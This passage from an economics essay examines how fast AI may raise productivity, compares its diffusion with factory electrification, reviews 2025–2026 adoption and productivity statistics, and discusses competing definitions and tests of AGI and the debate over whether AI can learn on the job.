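Chips and robots add nothing to output until someone uses them, and a long delay can spread a large gain so thinly that annual growth rises only slightly. In Jones and Tonetti's example, free and unlimited cognitive work raises output by 19%. That adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth if the gain arrives within five years, but only 0.4 points if it takes forty, which is hard to spot in economic statistics.

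Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with three older inventions. The light bulb made almost all work easier and safer, but its effect on growth ended once every workplace had good lighting. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because people kept finding new products and better factory designs that used it. The compound microscope made research itself more productive, so its effect could last even longer. Baily and colleagues find signs that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they note that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb inventions of this importance.

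### Where the time goes

A company that buys an AI system often has to change who does what before it gains much. If software drafts an insurance decision in seconds but the file then waits a week for a manager's signature, customers will hardly notice. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that this is common. Earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI takes over, so the remaining delays tend to be in other steps.

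People also have to check AI's work. Suppose a lawyer needs eight hours to write a contract and two hours to check one. AI that drafts contracts instantly makes the lawyer four times as productive, but a better drafting system adds nothing more unless it makes so few mistakes that the lawyer can spend less time checking. Hospitals have good reason to be careful. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) reports that a tool for predicting sepsis sold by the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

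The law can require a human decision even when the machine is reliable. Doctors remain liable for malpractice if they follow a chatbot's bad advice, and they must obey professional codes and the rules for medical devices. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, but the increase was small even though the models improved a lot over that year. Legal delays are the hardest to forecast. A legislature can end them with one vote, but they can also last for decades, as with air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology.

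Clinical trials take years because doctors must wait to see what a drug does to patients. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, instant discovery shortens the total from twelve years to eight. Long trials delay new drugs but don't necessarily limit how many arrive. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates and hospitals can test them all at once, ten times as many drugs reach patients eight years later.

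The delay does more lasting harm when each round of research has to wait for the results of the last. If every round makes a treatment twice as effective and takes eight years, the treatment improves by 9% a year, however clever the researchers are. Trials also need patients and staff, so hospitals may not be able to run ten times as many. Construction has similar limits, because a country needs enough crews to build on many sites at once, and the concrete on each site must set before the next floor goes up.

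### How factories switched to electricity

Economic historians have studied one such delay in detail. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the power from the shafts down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped every machine in the room.

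Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories began to use "group drive", in which each workshop had its own motor and a shorter shaft. A few manufacturers gave every machine its own motor, which was known as "unit drive". By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to prevail for large machines, but group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

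The table's figures are Devine's, except the electric share for 1919, which comes from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
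| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919, while electricity's share of factory power rose from almost nothing to half. Over the next ten years, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year. This faster growth began 36 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

Cheaper power explains very little of the gain from electrifying factories. Devine estimates that driving machinery probably made up about 5% of production costs. In the formula that Jones and Tonetti use, with σ at 0.3, making an input with that cost share free raises output by only 2.2%. Yet manufacturers who switched to electric drive often reported 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Once the shafts were gone, they could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. The US Government Printing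 Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

The formula misses this gain because it assumes that improving one task leaves the others unchanged. Reorganisation, usually cited as a reason to expect slow growth, produced most of the benefits of electricity, although it also delayed them by decades. An estimate of AI's effect based only on the cost of the tasks it takes over could be too low because it leaves out the gains from reorganisation.

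David and Wright give several reasons for the long delay. Many old factories still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, partly because town governments no longer regulated the utilities. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, which made labour scarce, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to other prices were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Firms therefore had a reason to save labour just as they were putting up new buildings during an investment boom. Because the 36-year delay depended on events unrelated to motors, it isn't an exact guide to how long AI will take.

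The surge was also much smaller outside factories. During the 1920s, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing, 14% on farms and 22%, or 2% a year, in the private economy as a whole. That economy-wide rate is well above the 1.2% a year that private business has averaged since 1950, but nowhere near explosive growth.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to use those products, and the slower changes in organisations and law that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough does not speed up the later stages by the same amount.

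They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its availability doesn't show how many people use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a time of much stronger AI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They are equally critical of people who expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles and people who treat today's institutions as fixed and welcome the obstacles. Their examples of the second attitude are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer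 than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI.

Once Kapoor and colleagues find a bottleneck, they ask how it could be eased. If clinical trials hold back new medicines, they ask how much of the testing computers could simulate and how regulators could work differently. Their forecast depends partly on policy, because a government that took their advice and reformed drug testing would bring forward the gains they expect to be slow.

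Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter in 2025 that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a sudden breakthrough should change readers' view of the theory, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence on use and output can test the theory. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

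The weakest part of their case is the claim that better AI cannot remove limits that lie outside the system. It is convincing for a trial that has to follow patients for five years. It is much less convincing for checking, since people check less when a system makes fewer mistakes, or for reorganisation, since a sufficiently capable system could fit into an office as a new employee does. (Some researchers go further and regard slow adoption as mainly a sign that AI still lacks an important ability.)

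### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

There is a good case that AI will raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did. The IMF (2025) notes that the productivity gains from computing were faster and larger than the early gains from steam, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technologies. AI also has an advantage over electric motors because most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, so firms don't have to rebuild their workplaces to use it.

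The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, so the later figures aren't comparable. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share saying yes to the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, which suggests that liability and regulation have not kept AI out of that sector altogether. If the overall share keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, it will pass half in late 2029.

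In the October data that Willison (2026) charts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Electric motors took 26 years to supply a quarter of factory power, while AI reached a quarter of US businesses less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. But the AI figure counts any business where one person asked a chatbot one question, so it doesn't measure how much of the work AI does, as the figure for motors does.

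Hours of use give a fairer comparison. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In it, 69% of the firms used AI and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, close to the share electric motors had in 1899. The comparison is rough, because executives are not typical workers and their hours leave out AI agents that work unattended. Use may also have grown since the survey. Still, it shows that most firms can adopt a technology while using it for little of their work.

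Another reply to the electrification story is that companies run by AI would have nothing to reorganise. A new firm can design its work around AI from the start, as the builders of new factories in the 1920s could leave out the shafts. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use in younger firms, which fits this argument.

New firms still need time to grow. Suppose that companies built around AI produce 0.1% of output today and double their share every year. They would have about 6% after six years and half of all output after nine. That would be much faster than electrification, but the effect on national growth would be small for most of those nine years. An AI-run drug company would also have to wait for the same trials as its competitors, and an AI-run law firm would need a licensed lawyer. The argument is therefore strongest for software, advertising and other businesses that need few permits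 and can deliver their product online.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the more general objection that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. That is correct, and it makes the early statistics harder to interpret.

### What the statistics show so far

When the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Fewer than one in five firms used AI at the time, so if all the changes happened at those firms, roughly a quarter of them reported some effect on employment.

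Even that may read too much into the answers. Two years earlier, more firms reported an effect on jobs (5.4%) than said they used AI (about 5%), although the question about use was narrower then. In the executives' survey, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

National productivity looks better. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the pandemic year of 2020. The first estimate, published a month earlier, was 3.6%. That 1.3-point revision is larger than most estimates of AI's yearly effect, so a single quarter is very weak evidence of gains from AI.

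Productivity rose by 2.4% over the full year. Given the strong third quarter, growth in the three quarters before it must have averaged only about 1.6% a year. The full-year figure is close to the 2.3% average since the end of 2019. That average is well above the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the 2.2% average since 1947, so productivity growth has recovered from a poor decade. AI can explain at most part of the recovery, because the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT.

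Output per hour fell by 0.1% in manufacturing over the past year but rose by 5.0% in corporations outside finance. AI could explain this difference if it were speeding up office work but not factory work, but so could other causes. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, faster automation would lower this share. However, the share has been declining since about 2000, so the new low can't be attributed to recent AI.

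Total output in the same part of the economy, which makes up about three quarters of GDP, grew by 2.6% over the year. Some of this growth came from building data centres rather than from using AI. The four largest builders plan to spend up to $330 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, equal to about 1% of US GDP. If they spent it all on American goods and services, it would add about one percentage point to growth before adjusting for inflation. But they also build abroad and import many of their chips, neither of which adds to US GDP. If half the money goes abroad, the direct contribution is about half a point. Other builders would add to that, so investment in AI could well account for a noticeable part of recent growth even if AI had not yet made its users more productive.

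The executives expect AI to have more effect over the next three years. On average, they predict that it will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' predicted productivity gain is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, several times Acemoglu's 2024 forecast and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's.

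Executives know their own firms but are badly placed to foresee future competitors or discoveries made elsewhere. Their forecast is a useful guide to what existing companies plan to do with AI, but much less useful for predicting growth in the 2030s. Forecasts that allow for full automation differ far more, as the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu showed.

These data are good enough to show that explosive growth has not begun. If productivity growth rose to 6% or more and stayed there, the official figures would show it within a year or two, despite the revisions. But they can't show whether growth will accelerate later. According to History News Network, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Even in 1919, anyone extending the trend of the previous twenty years would have predicted a 13% rise in factory output per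 hour over the next decade, but the actual rise was 72%.

Technologies that never amount to much also start slowly, so a slow start is not evidence of a later surge. Hours of use and results at individual firms would be better early signs than national productivity. If firms that produce a tenth of the country's output became 10% more productive, national productivity would rise by only 1%, and the next revision to the data could easily hide that gain.

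## What counts as AGI, and how much does one missing ability matter?

AI's own limits may cause part of the delay in using it, because a firm has less reason to reorganise around a system that can do only parts of a job. AI that could do nearly everything people do with their minds would not have this limitation. It is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and people disagree about whether it already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

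*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test. AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman said this was no longer so and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### An educated adult, most work or any remote worker

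*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition covers abilities that educated people generally share but leaves out physical skills and specialised knowledge, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do a tax lawyer's job.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Kagi News, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate*, 2026). 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, notes that consciousness and humanlike thinking are not required. Whether physical work counts matters a lot. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of all labour income, so AI that beat people at all cognitive work but couldn't do physical work would be right on the boundary of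 "most".

The word "most" also allows for many bottlenecks. If machines did half of all tasks in unlimited amounts and all workers moved to the other half, output would rise to only about 2.7 times its original level, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3.

Forecasters sometimes use a stricter standard, under which AI must be able to replace any remote worker, meaning anyone who works entirely through a computer. Such a system would need the specialist's knowledge as well as the common abilities, and would have to follow a project for months. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, tracks AGI and the automation of remote labour as separate milestones, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

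An AI that forgot everything overnight would not match an educated adult and could not replace every remote worker. It might still meet OpenAI's definition of AGI if firms could organise most work so that the forgetting did no harm.

Whether AI counts as AGI also depends on which people it is compared with. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, compares it with skilled people. Todd explains this choice in *Do we already have AGI?* by noting that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. Under the framework, AI counts as "competent AGI" when it beats the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework's 2025 update still rated existing systems one level lower, as "emerging".

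### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition into a score. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and they measure it by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
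|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Say what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
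| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. AI has improved enormously since 2025, but some of that progress could not raise the score. GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test, but GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics because the scale stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. The score is therefore much better at showing where AI falls short of people than how far it exceeds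 them.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025), Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but they thought storing memories would take a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. The 95% threshold is a good choice because a system with no lasting memory could reach 90%, but passing 95% requires more than half the points for every ability.

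Tests designed for people may also mislead when given to AI. A person with a large vocabulary usually reasons well too, so a short test can provide evidence about abilities it doesn't measure. AI abilities may not go together in this way. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites research that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and again by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions.

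### How Google DeepMind would compare AI with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, proposes giving tests to a sample of adults, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not do. Both frameworks divide the mind into ten parts, but the parts differ. Eight of DeepMind's are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

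Learning and memory are separate here because an AI can fail to learn a correction at all, or learn it and then forget it within days.

The evaluation has three steps:

1. Give the AI many tasks for each ability. Developers must not have seen them, and an independent party should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools.
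3. Work out, for each ability, what percentage of the people the AI outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentages, which Burnell and colleagues don't combine into a total. A system below the median person on any ability would probably struggle with some real work, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings.

Few people are likely to be above the median on every ability. If scores on ten abilities followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be. A machine that met this standard would be more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with, so narrowly failing on one ability is weak evidence that a machine is less general than a typical adult.

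So far this is a plan, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues show are of imaginary systems. They say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and acknowledge that nobody has yet established how much a weakness in one ability harms performance at real work.

### Every average assumes something about substitution

Suppose an AI scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. Its ordinary average is 91, which sounds close to complete. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 79. The harmonic mean, which follows the same formula as output in the earlier ten-task economy, is 53.

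These averages are all special cases of the formula economists use to combine tasks into output, with abilities in place of tasks. Choosing an average therefore means choosing an elasticity of substitution.

| Way of averaging | Equivalent σ | Nine abilities at 100, one at 10 | Nine at 100, one at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | infinite | 91 | 95 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 79 | 93 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 53 | 91 |
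| Same formula with Jones and Tonetti's σ | 0.3 | 26 | 86 |
| Lowest score only | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The ordinary average treats abilities as perfect substitutes, so ten extra points for mathematics offset ten lost points for memory. With σ at 0.3, raising the weakest ability from 10 to 50 more than triples the overall score, while the ordinary average rises by 4 points. Once the weakest ability reaches 50, four of the five methods give an overall score of at least 86. The choice of average therefore matters most when an ability is almost absent, as memory storage was in GPT-5.

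Fourati (2025) makes this argument against the ten-ability score in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Fourati instead computes the total using a range of averages, from the harmonic mean to the ordinary average, and takes the mean of the results. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

The objection to the ordinary average is sound, but the 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles one zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric and harmonic means exactly zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to 39%, and the overall measure from 24% to about 36%. No test of memory is precise enough to distinguish 1% from almost nothing. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model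 scored 18% and 10%, but this is poor support because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because any weighted average lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights don't reflect how much other abilities depend on memory, and suggests weights based mainly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people. But Reynolds's example gives reasoning 14% and memory storage only 7%, which raises GPT-5's score to 64%.

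No single σ can be right for all work, because jobs need different abilities. An AI without lasting memory can translate a letter, but it can't look after a client for a year. If 30% of cognitive tasks need lasting memory, AI that lacks it can do at most 70% of them, whatever its average score. People do the rest, and those tasks become the weak links. Predicting the economic effect of a missing ability therefore requires knowing how many tasks depend on it, which the ten-ability score doesn't measure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can hide a crippling weakness, and recommend publishing the full profile of abilities.

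### What happens when an AI loses its train of thought

One experiment shows how far other abilities can make up for weak memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people.

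ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two conditions. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses any history that gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
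| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scores almost perfectly at every setting when its reasoning is kept. With notes only, its score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, so more thinking makes up for some of the lost memory. But that is still well below its score with reasoning kept, and the maximum-effort run cost more, at about $26,000 compared with $17,000. Memory and reasoning behave like complements in these games, although the odd result with no reasoning at all shows that the relationship isn't smooth.

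An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after a similar change. Under the original conditions, it had to work out the game again at every move, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone, and now publishes both scores. It does not regard even a score of 99.9% as proof of AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules.

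Both conditions concern memory within a single game. Neither shows whether Astra would play better next week because of what it learned today.

### When does a workaround count as an ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up a weakness. Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A programmer can put an entire project into it, and the model will answer as if it remembered the project. Another example is web search, which can make up for unreliable recall of facts.

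A long context window substitutes well for memory over an afternoon but poorly over a year. If an assistant's work produces 100,000 tokens of records a day, a million-token window is full after ten days, and after 250 working days the records are 25 times what the window can hold. Even when everything fits, the model has to process the whole history to use one line of it, which is slow and expensive, and it can still miss the line.

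Reynolds proposes two ways to expose such substitutes. One is to retest the AI later, since tests done in one sitting cannot detect whether it loses what it learned. An evaluator teaches the AI something, checks that it has learned it, and then asks again after one, three and seven days, each time in a fresh session with no tools or earlier text. If the AI gets 80% right at first and 20% a week later, it has kept a quarter of what it learned.

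The other approach is to weaken the support and see how much performance drops. In an invented example, two systems both score 80% at retrieving facts. The first drops to 70% when its database is damaged and to 65% without it, so Reynolds counts the database as a real extension of its ability. The second relies on text in its context window and drops to 45% when that text is damaged and to 20% without it, so Reynolds would say it never had the ability.

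Retesting after a delay is a clear improvement, but removing the support is a questionable standard. Accountants would also do very badly without ledgers, and nobody would take that as evidence that they are incompetent. Burnell and colleagues prefer to judge the whole system, including its built-in tools, by what it achieves, and to give people the same tools. They admit that a history test with web access then measures the ability to search instead of memory.

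An engineer deciding which part of a model to improve should test it without tools. Someone predicting AI's effect on the economy should allow tools, because firms will use them, and should make the test last as long as the job and count the full cost. By that standard, a long context counts as memory for reviewing a contract, but to manage a client over a year, the system would have to find what it stored in March and use it in November without a reminder.

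Files and search may soon be good enough for storing facts. It is less clear that they can replace the skill a person gains from a year of practice, so the dispute over continual learning is also about acquiring skill.

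## Is learning on the job the decisive missing ability?

New employees usually become more useful over their first few months, but a language model drafts a firm's hundredth report with the same abilities it had when it drafted the first. Researchers use the term continual learning for lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Some people think its absence is the main reason AI has not taken over more office work.

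### Why a released model stays the same

A model's knowledge and skills are stored in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed after release. What a user tells the model goes into its context and affects its answers only while it stays there. A new session starts with an empty context. In a long session, the software makes room by replacing older text with a summary, which is called compaction, and the model loses anything the summary omits.

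Developers could keep training the model on data from its work, but new training can overwrite old skills because many skills share the same weights. Suppose a tiny model answers question A with the sum of its two weights and question B with the first weight alone. The correct answers are 2 for A and 3 for B. Both weights start at 1, so the model gets A right but answers 1 to B. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because the second has no effect on B. The model now gets B right but answers 4 to A. Training on both questions together would have led to weights of 3 and −1, which give the correct answer to each.

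Bosch, the German engineering company, has this problem with the models that predict when its factory machines need maintenance. The models had to cover 25 product configurations over five years, and updating them for a new configuration could worsen their predictions for older ones. According to *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), retraining on all the old data is often infeasible because the machines produce too much of it.

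### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers (not the chip analyst Dylan Patel quoted earlier), made the best-known case that this gap is decisive. He first published it on his podcast's website in June 2025 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) and extended it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025).

Patel thinks people are useful at work more because they build up context and make small improvements with practice than because of their raw intelligence. For example, the editors of his podcast became good by noticing what its audience responded to, without anyone having to design a training course for each part of their work.

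Patel then argues that models cannot learn like this. He compares teaching them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next one, who has never played either. A model does pick up Patel's style after a few corrected paragraphs, but loses it when the session ends. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, would even undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the session summary did not record the reason for it.

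Patel concludes that firms can't get ordinary labour from models, however well the models do on single tasks. In June 2025 Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In the December essay, Patel rejects the idea that firms are merely slow to adopt AI. Patel argues that firms hire strangers all the time, and that an AI that learned like a person would be easier to take on because it could read the company's messages in minutes.

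The last premise is that training each skill separately does not scale. AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel accepts that this makes sense for common tools but argues that most jobs also need skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told Patel about having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel argues that nobody would build a training programme for how one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

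Whether they would depends on the price. Suppose a biologist paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes a week on the judgement. A $5,000 classifier would take almost ten years to pay for itself, while one that an AI agent built for $100 would take ten weeks. Commenting on the June essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that a training loop run by an AI could probably handle Patel's podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

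The claim about adoption is also too strong. Trials and licences would delay even a brilliant newcomer. Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue also shows that firms will pay a lot for models that don't learn on the job, though some of that demand may come from work like programming, where the project's files contain much of what a newcomer needs to know.

Greenblatt also objected in 2025 that something other than learning held models back on most useful tasks. They were often confused, or poor at carrying out long tasks. That objection has weakened as models have improved at long tasks. If abilities are complements, as in the bottleneck argument, progress on other abilities makes the missing one matter more.

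Patel expected the gap to close eventually, with large consequences. A thousand copies of a model working for a month would together gather 83 years of experience, and unlike people, they might be able to combine it. In June, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also commented on the essay, gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then. By December, Patel expected progress to be gradual, with human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years away. He also expected the millionth copy to learn little that the others had not.

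### Could better context and tools be enough?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the blog Interconnects, called continual learning as Patel describes it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In Lambert's view, models seem unable to learn a job mainly because nobody gives them the information an employee has. An AI model estimated that everything published on the blog came to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit into the context window of models that existed in 2025. Lambert expected better tools for managing such information in 2026 and, in 2027, systems that feel as if they adapt rapidly. These systems would not learn as people do, and Lambert sees no need for them to.

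In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz offered practical remedies. If a few corrected paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel can load a collection of them at the start of every session. If compaction loses the reason for an improvement in the code, a comment beside the code can preserve it, as it does for human programmers. Even the saxophone lesson looks less hopeless if the teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary, with a vast library of notes.

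Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with employees is unfair, because people take so much time and money to train. After their first degree, American doctors spend four years at medical school and several more in a residency, and many other employees bring in no profit for years. Few firms have put comparable effort into teaching an AI one job.

These replies are convincing when the lesson has been recorded. Examples can even teach things that nobody could put into words, such as a writer's style. But much of what an employee learns, such as which client dislikes phone calls, is never recorded, so a larger context window can't supply it. The system has to pick up such things on the job, retain them and use them at the right moment.

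### Keeping the whole history in context

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models gain from their own experience. It gives them sequences of related problems in six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. The model may send the database up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

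To separate learning from general ability, they ran each model with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A model that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it lacked, or 25%. The best system achieved roughly this gain.

| How the system keeps its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
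|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent that condenses its history | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Automatic retrieval of stored memories (Mem0) | not tested | 20.2% |
| The model's own notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | not tested | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notepad, but GPT-5.4 gained as much with Mem0 as with its full history. Some systems repeated early mistakes despite feedback. None learned much from a series of epidemiological studies, although experts had judged the pattern learnable. The longest sequence had only 90 problems. Keeping the full history would probably work less well over a year of work, because most of it would no longer fit in the model's context window.

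### Written notes

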